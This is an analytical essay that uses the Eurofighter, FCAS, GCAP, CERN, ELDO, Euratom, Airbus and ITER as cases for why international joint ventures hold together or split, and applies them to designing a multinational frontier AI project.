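Spain could not commit in Turin. Margaret Thatcher, Heseltine and British Aerospace contacted the Spanish within a day, and Spain signed on 12 September. France tried to interest Spain in the French aircraft in 1987 and 1988, without success.

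### Eurofighter and Rafale

The four remaining countries built the Eurofighter Typhoon, later dividing production by planned orders, and France built the Rafale.

| | Eurofighter | Rafale |
|---|---|---|
| First prototype flight | 1994 | 1991 |
| Entry into service | 2003 | Early 2000s (navy), 2006 (air force) |
| Programme cost per aircraft | £126 million (Britain) | €160 million (France) |
| Ordered by export customers by December 2022 | 151 | More than 200 |

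The British cost comes from the National Audit Office's 2011 estimate of £20.2 billion to develop and buy 160 aircraft, and the French cost from a Senate estimate of €45.9 billion for 286 aircraft, in 2013 prices. At 2013 exchange rates, the British figure is roughly €150 million per aircraft, so France paid only slightly more for each one. The two estimates don't cover exactly the same things, and the aircraft differ, so the comparison is too rough to test Heseltine's 15–20 percent. But it suggests that France could afford to go alone, even though Ritchie notes that the Rafale cost France far more than it expected.

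Both aircraft were years late for their mid-1990s target. The end of the Cold War made them less urgent, and the Eurofighter partners kept quarrelling after France left. The final dispute with France over weight had concerned a quarter of a tonne, but in January 1986 the partners' companies reported that an aircraft meeting all the requirements would weigh about 10.5 tonnes, three quarters of a tonne more than the Turin figure.

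West Germany then held out for a radar that it thought cheaper and less risky, while the other three countries preferred a better one from Ferranti, a British company in financial trouble. They settled the dispute only in May 1990, eighteen months after signing the main development contracts. Another British company, GEC, had bought Ferranti's radar business, and GEC and its partners guaranteed Germany against extra costs of up to 200 million Deutschmarks. The guarantee resolved the dispute because Germany wanted protection from a large bill.

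Warren (2022), in *The Eurofighter Consortium’s Development of the Typhoon Fighter Aircraft*, counted 682 Eurofighter orders by December 2022, including 151 from five export customers. The Rafale won no foreign orders until 2015 but then overtook the Eurofighter in exports, with 80 aircraft for the United Arab Emirates alone. France could sell the Rafale without needing a partner's permission, whereas Germany held up a British sale of 48 Eurofighters to Saudi Arabia until January 2024. The Rafale also appealed to countries that did not want to buy American, according to Shephard Media's *How geopolitics and new military alliances are disrupting combat aircraft procurement*.

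### The Future Combat Air System

Emmanuel Macron and Angela Merkel launched FCAS in 2017. Spain joined in 2019, according to Forecast International's *Trilateral FCAS Program at a Crossroads Amid Workshare Dispute* (2025). The new fighter was to replace the Rafale and the Eurofighter from about 2040 and fly with drones linked to it by a secure network called the combat cloud. Dassault would lead work on the fighter, and Airbus, representing Germany and Spain, would lead work on the drones.

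The companies began to argue early. RUSI's *FCAS*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, says that before the project could enter a new phase in 2022, heads of government had to step in to settle the division of work and access to technology that each company already owned. In 2025 Dassault and Airbus declined to submit the bids needed for the next phase.

That July the German publication Hartpunkt reported a French demand for 80 percent of the work. The Aviationist's *Dassault Seeks 80% of FCAS Workshare to Get the Delayed Program Moving* (2025) later attributed the demand to Dassault, while Shephard Media's *France pushes for 80% workshare as FCAS programme nears critical development stage* attributed it to the French government. The three countries had planned to take a third each. If France had taken 80 percent and Germany and Spain had split the rest equally, each would have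 had 10 percent.

Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, denied asking for 80 percent of the work. Tran (2025) reports in *How to Manage the New Fighter Project* that Trappier wanted a prime contractor with clear authority, instead of subcontracts assigned according to what each country paid. That arrangement might have worried Germany almost as much, because a prime contractor that chooses its own suppliers can end up with any share of the work.

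The companies also clashed over patents, sensitive data and future revenue, according to Müller and Issel's *Why the Franco-German FCAS fighter jet project failed*. Airbus said it accepted Dassault as prime contractor, but it wanted what it called "interdependency". SLDinfo's *From Fighter to Cloud* reports that Dassault wanted Airbus as a subcontractor.

In February 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said publicly that France needed an aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons and Germany did not. DW's *Will Franco‑German differences sink €100bn fighter jet plan?* (2026) quotes him as calling this difference a real problem of requirements and "not a political dispute". Airbus suggested building two different fighters within one programme. In March Trappier said the project was dead if Airbus would not work with Dassault.

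The two governments appointed a French and a German mediator that month, but neither could find a solution. Merz and Macron concluded in early June that they could not break the deadlock, and officials announced the end of the joint fighter on 8 June. Space War's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026) quotes a German official as saying that the companies would not be able to come together. The French presidency said that the German authorities thought they could put no more pressure on the companies.

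The combat cloud and the drones survived the split and will enter the next phase of development, according to Aviation Week's *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce* (2026). Rinke (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, describes keeping the name FCAS for the remaining work as a way for Macron to save face. In April, RUSI had doubted that cooperation on the other parts would last without a common fighter, so the split may still widen.

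### What the partners have done since June

*FCAS-Aus* (Kleinschmidt) reports that eight defence companies offered to develop a fighter soon after the split. But Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, ruled out a purely German aircraft because he thought German industry could not build one alone. *Pistorius* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that the minister expects to choose between two options by the end of March 2027. Germany could join the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), the fighter project of Britain, Italy and Japan, or Airbus could develop an aircraft with other European partners for the early 2040s.

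A leaked paper from his ministry preferred a project with Sweden and Spain, on the grounds that the three countries had similar military needs. Linnemann (2026) points out in *Schweden oder Briten* that somebody may have leaked it to improve Germany's position in talks with Britain. Sweden had made no firm commitment, and nobody could be sure that Airbus would work better with the Swedish company Saab than it had with Dassault.

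Spain would be a partner in a new European project and has no national fighter to fall back on. Dassault is widely expected to develop a successor to the Rafale on its own. Trappier said in March that France could build one for less than €50 billion (Tran 2026, *Coalition of the Unwilling*).

### Fear, requirements or company interests?

Fear of a partner's industrial lead may explain the two splits. Other possible explanations are that the countries needed aircraft too different to combine in one design, or that the companies protected their own business at their governments' expense.

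| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Fear of a partner's lasting lead | A government refuses to share know-how at any reasonable price, or accepts a worse aircraft to stop a partner from learning |
| Incompatible requirements | Talks fail even after the partners agree on leadership and work, and each then builds the aircraft it had asked for |
| Companies protecting themselves | Governments want a deal that their companies reject, and cooperation goes better where no company has a lead to protect |

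Differences over requirements mattered a great deal in the 1985 split. Once France was free to choose, it built a lighter aircraft with smaller engines. The Rafale's M88 engine produces 75 kilonewtons of thrust, compared with 90 for the Eurofighter's engine, and a naval version of the Rafale flies from a French aircraft carrier. France's requirements were therefore probably more than a negotiating trick. But France also insisted on leading the design, and no choice of weight or thrust would have satisfied that demand.

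Dassault had its own reasons to prefer that the talks fail. The French prime minister told Thatcher that France's "technicians" opposed the joint fighter but President Mitterrand strongly favoured it. But Ritchie says Mitterrand became closely involved only that summer. French officials had supported Dassault for most of the talks, and a government that badly wanted a deal could have intervened much sooner.

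There is less evidence of fear. British officials watched French gains closely and complained that France had become Europe's leading fighter exporter. A cabinet committee told negotiators to make every effort to prevent France from leading work on the airframe. But the same committee was ready to give France a quarter of the work, and the Turin agreement kept a place open for France. In October 1985 Mitterrand proposed that French companies take part in the Eurofighter and the other countries' companies in the Rafale, which a government would be unlikely to suggest if it feared its partners would learn too much.

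FCAS comes closer to the relative-gains argument. Fiott (2026) describes a French fear that Germany and Airbus only wanted to acquire the technology to build fighters on their own. The Germans complained that Dassault wanted their money without giving them any control or developing technology with them. France might have expected Germany, with its much larger defence budget, to turn any technology it acquired into a lasting industrial lead.

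Dassault would have had good reason to protect its designs even if the French government had no fear of relative gains, since a stronger Airbus could compete with it for export orders. Records of what Airbus offered for access to Dassault's technology would help to show whether commercial interest or government fear was the reason. Dassault was bargaining if it refused only because the price was too low, but fear would be much more plausible if Paris turned down a price that would have covered all of Dassault's likely losses.

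Differing requirements seem a less convincing main cause of the 2026 split than of the 1985 one. Fiott points out that the partners had earlier agreed on common requirements, and that the project always had to meet France's military needs, so somebody should have raised the mismatch sooner. Merz raised it publicly after months of argument about leadership. Müller and Issel say that Airbus's proposal for two versions deepened the tensions. If requirements were the main obstacle, that proposal should have helped. But building two versions would also have given up much of the saving from a shared aircraft, so Dassault may have had sound economic reasons to dislike the idea.

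The companies' interests explain more of the 2026 split. Merz and Macron both said they wanted the project, but the companies failed to submit bids. Pistorius blamed mainly industrial tensions, and an Airbus executive called the end of the joint fighter the "right and only possible solution". The combat cloud survived, which is consistent with this explanation because Dassault had no long-established lead there to protect. Fiott recommends that future European projects concentrate on technologies that no single partner has already mastered.

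Governments that fail have an interest in blaming companies. France and Germany each own about 10 percent of Airbus, and France is also a major customer of Dassault, but Chatham House's *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it's dead* (2026) concludes that governments have few tools to make a defence company cooperate. RUSI adds that Bavaria, where much of Germany's combat aircraft industry is based, had strong political influence in Merz's coalition. Both leaders could probably have pressed harder, but neither was willing to accept the political damage.

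### Did anyone refuse a better deal?

The test for relative-gains fear is whether a state rejected a deal that would have left it better off than its outside option. The 1985 deal would have lowered France's costs but given it only about a quarter of the work. France would also have had to accept a heavier aircraft, probably without a French engine and unsuited to its carriers. By Heseltine's estimate, going alone cost 15–20 percent more. France's refusal doesn't show relative-gains fear, because a French government that cared nothing about British or German gains could reasonably have thought this worth paying to keep all the work and get the aircraft it wanted.

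The sums in 2026 were larger. A third of a €100 billion programme would have cost France about €33 billion. If Trappier is right, a French fighter will cost up to €50 billion, or as much as half again. This comparison probably understates the extra cost of going alone, because the €100 billion also covered drones and the cloud. France seems to have given up a better deal financially, but it keeps the design work and control over exports, and avoids the risk that Germany will later change its mind about nuclear or naval features. If the French government values these benefits at more than €17 billion, its refusal again makes sense without relative-gains fears.

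Germany's choice is harder to judge because its best outside option is not yet clear. It could not build a fighter alone, yet it turned down a junior role with Dassault before securing a place elsewhere. If in March 2027 it ends up with a later aircraft and less of the work than Dassault had offered, it will appear to have refused a better deal, but it might have overestimated what Britain or Sweden would give it. German industry also insists on equal partnership, so Germany may have refused because the division of work seemed unfair.

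Optimism about outside options could have ended the project even if neither side cared about the other's gain. Suppose that A and B can produce 16 units together. If each expects 4 alone, many divisions of the 16 leave both better off. If each comes to expect 8.5 alone, they would need 17, so no division would satisfy both. In the fighter project, each side had less to lose from a split than when the project began. Germany's defence budget had grown a great deal since 2017, and Dassault had sold many more Rafales. RUSI adds that Germany had earlier made concessions on the fighter partly to protect a joint tank project with France, but German tank makers were now growing fast without it.

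### The British, Italian and Japanese fighter

Britain, Italy and Japan launched GCAP in December 2022 and want the aircraft in service by 2035. Their companies own equal shares of Edgewing, the joint firm that designs it. Each country also got a visible role in the programme's leadership. Britain hosts Edgewing's headquarters, its first chief executive is Italian, and a Japanese official was the first to lead the intergovernmental organisation that oversees the firm.

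Equal shares were easier to accept because none of the three countries had a company like Dassault, which had recent experience of building a whole fighter on its own and a government ready to pay for another. Britain and Japan both wanted a large, long-range aircraft. Fighter exports were also less of a problem between them, since Japan had hardly any to protect.

GCAP has frictions too. In April 2025 Italy's defence minister publicly complained that Britain was not fully sharing its technology with Italy and Japan. Chatham House thinks the programme is more secure than FCAS was, but reports that the British Treasury worries about controlling an international project's costs. RUSI mentions concerns about funding and the pace of work. GCAP has lasted four years, but FCAS was also intact after four, so it is too early to call GCAP's structure a success.

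Germany's possible entry is the next difficulty. In October the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, invited Germany to take part. A few weeks later the Financial Times reported that Italy's defence minister would oppose an equal role for Germany and offer it observer status instead. Linnemann (2026), in *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*, relays the newspaper's explanation that Italy and Japan feared delay and a smaller share of the work for their own companies. The Italian government denied opposing Germany and described observer status as a first step towards full membership. Germany would find observer status hard to accept because observers would have no part in designing the aircraft.

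Under Hartley's rules of thumb, each partner would pay about 13 percent less with four equal partners than with three, but development would take about 10 percent longer, which is more than a year on a thirteen-year programme. Each existing partner's share of the work would also fall from a third to a quarter. The delay could easily be longer, since Germany would join after the others have agreed on a structure.

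Italy and Japan would bear these costs themselves, so they could object to German entry without fearing German gains. If Germany offered to pay for the delay and leave Italian and Japanese companies' existing work alone, and the two countries still refused, that would be better evidence of such fear.

### How an AI model differs from a fighter

Because a fighter is built in parts, partners can disagree about the airframe and still develop drones or a network together, as France and Germany are trying to do. Members of an AI project could likewise keep sharing data centres and safety tests after a quarrel, but the main training run would be much harder to divide. If they cannot agree on who leads it, they may have no joint model.

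Different national requirements should harm a joint AI project less than a joint fighter project. Every aircraft in a shared design may have to carry extra weight because one customer needs planes that can land on a ship. The members of an AI project can train one model and adapt copies to their own needs, so a French military version need not make the German hospital version worse. They could still disagree about what the original model should learn, especially if one government wants a strong cyber weapon and another does not, but they would not have to settle every detail of its use in advance.

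The most important difference from an AI project is that a fighter cannot be copied. A government that leaves a fighter project may take drawings and experienced engineers with it, but it still needs factories, suppliers and many years to build an aircraft. A government that leaves an AI project with the weights can use the model as soon as it has enough chips. Dassault's worry about teaching a future competitor would therefore be much more serious in AI, because a partner could take the finished product as well as some of the knowledge behind it.

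Copying would also make a split less wasteful, since each member could leave with a working model instead of paying to develop another. But it would make threats to leave more believable. Members with full copies would have the most bargaining power just after a successful training run, when they had the newest model and would soon have to pay for the next one.

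## What keeps a joint research venture together and what breaks it

France could afford to lose the joint fighter because Dassault could build one alone. Members of other ventures have quarrelled just as badly and stayed. One way to compare them is to say that a member stays as long as:

V − k(W − V) ≥ O − C

V is what the member will get from now on if it stays, W is what its partner will get, and k is the weight the member puts on the gap. O is the value of its outside option, counting any gap that would remain after it left, and C is the cost of leaving. The condition adds Lieshout's outside option and a cost of leaving to Grieco's formula, and nobody has tested this combined version.

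C includes any money a member would still owe after leaving, but not money it has already spent, because that money is gone whether the member stays or leaves.

In the earlier example, A gets 10 from the project, B gets 6, and B's outside option is worth 4. With k = 0.4, B values staying at 4.4. Four kinds of change could drive it out:

| What changes | Value of staying | Outside option | Cost of leaving needed to keep B in |
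|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.4 | 4 | None |
| B learns enough to do better alone | 4.4 | 5 | 0.6 |
| An outsider offers B a better deal | 4.4 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| A pulls ahead, from 10 to 13 | 3.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Everyone's gains shrink by a fifth | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 |

If B ignored the gap, it would stay in every row, even if there were no penalty for leaving. Fear therefore makes a member more likely to leave over problems unrelated to its partner. This makes the historical cases harder to interpret, because a government that left over rising costs might have accepted them if it had trusted the other members.

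### CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 to study particles with machines that few of them could afford alone. Yugoslavia left in 1961 to save money, and Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. Neither paid a large share of the budget, so CERN carried on without them. By 2025 it had 25 members.

A more dangerous quarrel concerned the next accelerator. In 1968 Britain refused to help pay for a much larger machine, while several other members each wanted to host it. John Adams, who led the project, then proposed building it beside the existing laboratory, which cut the cost and ended the contest over the site. Britain joined after all, and the members approved the machine in February 1971.

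CERN's members had poor alternatives to membership. Krige and Russo (1994), in *Reflections on Europe in Space*, contrast high-energy physics, where governments subordinated their national programmes to the European one, with space, where cooperation was optional. CERN also publishes its results, so no member could use them to get far ahead of the others. Publication might have tempted members to leave and read the papers for free, but their physicists would have lost their say in the experiments.

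### ELDO and the Europa rocket

Britain cancelled its Blue Streak missile in April 1960 and looked for another use for the rocket. It persuaded France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands to build a satellite launcher on top of Blue Streak, with Australia providing the launch site. The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) formally began in February 1964. Britain built the first stage, France the second and Germany the third, and each government controlled its own contracts. Britain agreed to pay 38.79 percent of the cost (Krige and Russo, 2000, *A History of the European Space Agency*).

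By February 1966 Britain doubted that it should stay in the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), because it expected to gain less and its alternatives had improved. Its own stage, Blue Streak, had already flown, so most of its future payments would go towards the French and German stages. It complained that the estimated cost had more than doubled, that the work would take seven and a half years instead of five, and that American rockets would be cheaper. It had also hoped that sharing Blue Streak would help it into the Common Market, but President de Gaulle had vetoed its application in 1963.

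Britain's partners cut its share to 27 percent that summer, which kept it in the project for only a few more years. According to David Darling's online encyclopaedia, Britain and Italy left in 1969. According to SpaceNews, citing ESA, Britain gave up launcher development only after the rocket's last failure in 1971. The dates may differ because Britain kept supplying the first stage after it stopped supporting the wider programme.

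Britain stayed in ELDO when its partners reduced its bill, which suggests that it objected to the price more than to French and German progress. It could have feared their gains, because by 1966 it had spent almost £100 million on its stage of the rocket, twice what all its partners together had spent on ELDO, and was paying for them to catch up.

The German side was more clearly concerned with relative position. Max Mayer, who directed space research at the ministry in Bonn, wanted to make sure "no one can later say that Germany has been eclipsed by other countries". His answer was to build up a national programme alongside ELDO, and he did not propose leaving it.

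In 1965 most of the members' experts suggested dropping the French stage of the Europa rocket, which would have saved about $50 million. The French experts refused, because French companies would have lost work and France would have had no important part in the first launches into orbit. Europa never put a satellite into orbit. Its last version flew once, in November 1971, and exploded after about 150 seconds.

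The members closed ELDO in 1973. Krige and Russo give three reasons besides the failed launches: France had decided to lead development of a new rocket called Ariane, the United States had withdrawn an offer to work jointly on a space vehicle, and Britain wanted a single European space agency.

ELDO's sister organisation for satellites, ESRO, came close to breaking up too. In the mid-1960s France received about twice its proportionate share of ESRO contracts, while Spain and Denmark received only 30–40 percent of theirs. Spain threatened to leave in 1968 and Denmark in 1970. France then threatened to leave unless all members supported a European launcher, and Britain, Switzerland and Sweden replied that they could make the same threat.

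The European Space Agency (ESA) has lasted because a member that dislikes a programme can stay out of it without leaving the agency. ESA was founded in 1975 on terms the members had agreed in 1971 and 1973, which let each of them choose which programmes to pay for, apart from a compulsory science programme. The Dutch said that "unanimity cannot be commanded and participation cannot be compulsory". France, for example, paid for most of Ariane and ran it.

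### Euratom's reactors

The six founders of the Common Market also set up Euratom to develop nuclear power together. It began work in January 1958, and they gave it $215 million for research over five years and then $425 million for the next five. Its main reactor project was Orgel, at Ispra in Italy, which was cooled by an organic liquid. But France already had a large atomic energy commission with its own reactor design, and West Germany was building up a strong industry. Both hoped to sell reactors, so neither had much reason to pay for a joint design that would compete with its own.

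In 1958 the United States also agreed to help Euratom's six members build American-type reactors and to supply the fuel. France wanted the six to build a uranium enrichment plant together, but the others preferred to buy enriched uranium from the Americans. France built a plant alone and used it for its weapons.

When Euratom's second research programme ended in 1967, the members could not agree on a third and funded the work through one-year budgets. They abandoned the Orgel reactor project around the end of the decade. None of them left Euratom, because a member could spend its money at home and let the joint work decline. An AI coalition could fail in the same way if its members kept attending meetings but sent their best engineers and newest chips to national laboratories.

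Euratom did much better with fusion than with fission. In 1978 its members, by then including Britain, began building the JET fusion reactor in England after a long fight over the site, and JET ran until 2023. Members could sell fission reactors within a few years, whereas fusion was decades from a product. The fission and fusion projects had many of the same members, which makes this comparison more useful than most, although fusion research was also too expensive for some countries to do alone.

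### Airbus

The companies that built Airbus's aircraft stayed together despite having many commercial secrets. From December 1970 Airbus was a partnership of national companies. After British Aerospace joined in 1979, the French and German partners owned 37.9 percent each, the British 20 percent and the Spanish 4.2 percent. Each partner built its part of the aircraft and sold it to Airbus at a negotiated price without revealing its costs. A partner could therefore profit by charging Airbus more, and nobody knew exactly what an aircraft cost to make.

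Before Britain joined Airbus, Boeing tried to win the country over by offering British Aerospace work on the wings of its new 757. British Aerospace would have been Boeing's subcontractor, whereas at Airbus it could be a part-owner with a say in what to build. Britain chose Airbus, but British Airways still bought the 757 and Rolls-Royce made engines for it.

By the late 1990s the partners wanted to cut costs that the old structure hid. The French, German and Spanish companies merged in 2000 to form EADS, and Airbus became a single company in 2001. EADS owned 80 percent of it, and BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, owned 20 percent until it sold its stake in 2006.

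Tan and colleagues attribute much of Airbus's success to government funding and governments' promises to buy aircraft. Specialisation probably also helped, because a company that had made only wings for twenty years could not easily launch its own airliner. The partners also faced competition from Boeing. Each could accept uneven gains inside Airbus while all of them gained on the Americans, as Snidal's argument implies.

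National divisions persisted at Airbus after the merger. In 2006 the company found that wiring made in Germany did not fit the A380 airliners it was assembling in France, partly because engineers in the two countries had used different versions of the same design software. The aircraft was about two years late.

### ITER's American exit and return

The United States, the Soviet Union, the European Community and Japan began planning the ITER fusion reactor after a summit in 1985. In July 1998 their design agreement expired without an American signature, because Congress objected to the cost. James Sensenbrenner, who chaired the House science committee, complained that the partners had spent ten years and $1 billion designing something unaffordable, according to AIP's *ITER* (1998). Others in Congress doubted that ITER was the best type of reactor. The recorded objections in Congress did not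 include a fear that Japan or Europe would gain too much.

Most accounts date the American exit from ITER to 1998, but Physics World's *US rejoins ITER negotiations* (2003) dates it to 1999, probably because the energy secretary signed a one-year extension in September 1998. The remaining partners designed a cheaper reactor and, according to the National Academies' *A Review of the DOE Plan for U.S. Participation in ITER*, made changes that the United States had wanted. President Bush announced on 30 January 2003 that the United States would return. CORDIS's *US to pin its nuclear fusion hopes on ITER* reported that his government then planned to cancel a six-year-old national fusion project. Cancelling it would have left the United States with a weaker alternative to ITER.

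Next the members argued over the site. Japan gave way to France in June 2005 and received substantial concessions in return. Europe and Japan each promised €339 million for joint projects in Japan, according to a European Commission document. Europe also agreed to support a Japanese director-general and to give Japanese suppliers some of its own orders, worth about 10 percent of the construction cost.

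The final agreement, published by the European Union (2006), restricts withdrawal and makes it expensive. No member could give notice of withdrawal during the first ten years, and the host can never withdraw. A member that leaves still owes its whole share of the construction cost, and one that leaves once the reactor is running must also help pay to dismantle it.

These rules did not stop Congress from cutting the American contribution to zero for 2008. The United States still owed the money, but the agreement gives its partners no court in which to claim it. They can consult and ask for mediation, but any further step needs the consent of both sides.

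Since then ITER has become less attractive. The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) puts the expected American cost at $6.5 billion, at least twice the 2008 estimate after adjusting for inflation, and full operation has slipped to 2039. Meanwhile private fusion companies have raised more than $7.1 billion. The United States has stayed, although it could have given notice of withdrawal at any time since October 2017. If it had left, it would still have owed its share of the construction.

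Russia has stayed too, despite EU sanctions. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes how Europe still relies on Russian expertise and technology for the reactor. Members deliver about nine tenths of their contributions as finished parts and buildings, so if one left, the others would have to find another manufacturer as well as more money.

### Comparing the five

| Venture | Military use | Member able to go alone | Results members could withhold | Cost of leaving | Outcome |
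|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Almost none | None, for the largest machines | Few | Low | Has lasted since 1954 |
| ELDO | Some, as rockets can carry warheads | Britain and France | Rocket designs | Moderate, mostly political | Closed in 1973 |
| Euratom's reactors | Some | France and West Germany | Reactor designs | Low, as members could stay and spend elsewhere | Faded after 1967 |
| Airbus | Little at first | None, once the factories had specialised | Costs and manufacturing methods | High | One company since 2001 |
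| ITER | Little | Perhaps the United States | Trade secrets | Low at first, high since 2007 | US left and rejoined |

Joint work failed in the two ventures where strong members could proceed alone and had designs worth keeping to themselves. The fighter splits also fit this pattern. How much members would lose by leaving seems to matter less, since CERN has lasted even though its members would lose little.

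Five cases cannot establish any of this. They are famous, and dozens of forgotten research ventures might show a different pattern. Anyone filling in the table also knows how each venture turned out, and may decide that Britain "could go alone" because it left. Only ITER includes serious military rivals, and for decades it will not produce anything they could use against each other.

None of the departures clearly happened because a partner had pulled ahead, though governments that strongly fear falling behind may never join. A frontier AI project would differ from CERN, Airbus and ITER because it could combine serious military uses, at least one member able to proceed alone, and results that are easy to withhold.

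### Making it expensive to leave

Leicht expects members of his middle-power project to try to leave as their initial enthusiasm fades and voters turn against AI. To keep them in, he would have them commit most of their resources in advance and make any government that leaves early forfeit its equity.

Equity gives members the least reason to stay when the project is in trouble. Suppose a government pays $50 billion for a tenth of a project worth $500 billion. If the project falls behind and its value drops to $100 billion, the government would lose only $10 billion by leaving. A debt like ITER's would not shrink, but the partners would have to collect it. They would not have to collect money that members had already paid into a common fund, but few parliaments would hand over four years of contributions at once.

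Chips and data centres are harder to commit than money, because they are on some country's territory. If Leicht's three million chips were spread equally over six countries, a host that left could take half a million with it. The members could forbid hosts to leave, as ITER does, but with six hosts the ban might apply to most of the coalition.

Penalties for leaving do not reassure a nervous state, and they can keep it from signing. Suppose leaving reduces B's payoff by 1.8. If A later pulls ahead to 13, B gets 3.2 by staying and 2.2 by leaving, both less than the 4 it would have had if it had never joined. B should therefore sign only if it thinks the chance of A pulling that far ahead is below one in three. If leaving were free and restored the old balance, B could join, leave if A pulled ahead, and still have its 4.

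Staged payments are a gentler way to keep members in the project. Suppose a member pays 10 in five equal instalments for a model that will be worth 14 to it. At the start it expects a net gain of 4. After three instalments it has only 4 left to pay, so finishing brings a net gain of 10 and the member is much harder to lure away. Paying in stages also limits what it loses if a partner breaks the rules early. But if the project hands over a usable model after each stage, a member can take the latest one and skip the next payment.

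### Paying members to stay

A payment from A to B can hold B as firmly as a penalty, and it also narrows the gap between them:

| | Value of staying to B | The same, if A pulls ahead by 3 | Offer that would lure B away |
|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 4.4 | 3.2 | More than 0.4 |
| B must pay 1.8 to leave | 4.4 | 3.2 | More than 2.2 |
| A gives B 1 | 6.2 | 5.0 | More than 2.2 |

Giving member state B computing time, senior research posts or a copy of the weights could reduce its fear, whereas a new motorway would make it richer without making it safer.

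Compensation also rewards threats to leave. After Britain's success in 1966, every ELDO member could see that threatening to leave might lower its contribution. To discourage this, the AI project could announce in advance what it will compensate members for, such as hosting a data centre or losing a site, and refuse to improve the terms for a member that has just threatened to leave.

Leicht would spend about $80 billion on the public, through cheaper electricity for industry, payments to regions with data centres and dividends for people whom the project harms. He calls this "a package of bribes". The spending could stop an election from ending a country's membership, but it would not reassure a defence ministry worried about a partner.

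### When Washington bids for one member

The United States could lure away the member with the least reason to stay instead of outbidding the whole project, and Leicht names Britain as a likely target. In the example, an offer worth slightly more than 0.4 units is enough to win over B if B can leave without penalty. If the project then collapses, A and B's combined total falls from 16 units to 8, not counting the American payment.

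It also matters which member is targeted. Leicht proposes deterring an American chip embargo by threatening to withhold the machines and materials that chipmakers need. If the Netherlands left, the coalition could no longer threaten to withhold ASML's machines, which is its best threat.

The members could agree to negotiate with Washington only as a group, so that it had to offer them all the same terms. Krige and Russo think European governments stuck together on space partly because they had bargaining power with the Americans only when united. But a promise to negotiate jointly is easy to break, and each government would be tempted to ask Washington privately what it could get.

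A member should also consider how long the American offer would last. Data centres would remain, but Washington could withdraw an exemption from export controls as abruptly as it cut off Fable 5 in June 2026. If B thought there was an even chance of losing the benefit immediately, an offer of 2 would be worth only 1 to it. B's old partners also might not take it back.

### What a departing member keeps

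A member that leaves ITER keeps the rights it already has, and its withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice, one to two years later. In an AI project with the same rules that released new weights every three months, a departing member could receive four to eight more models before its withdrawal took effect, and perhaps show them to the government that had persuaded it to leave.

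The project could stop sharing new models with a member on the day it gives notice but let it keep using the ones it already has. The departing member's hospitals would not lose their service, and the remaining members would keep their later work to themselves. The departing member would still have its returning staff and everything they had learned.

A fearful government would want to keep as much as possible if its partners forced it out, but would want a departing partner to keep very little. The members would do best to agree on exit terms before the first training run, while none of them knows who will want to leave.
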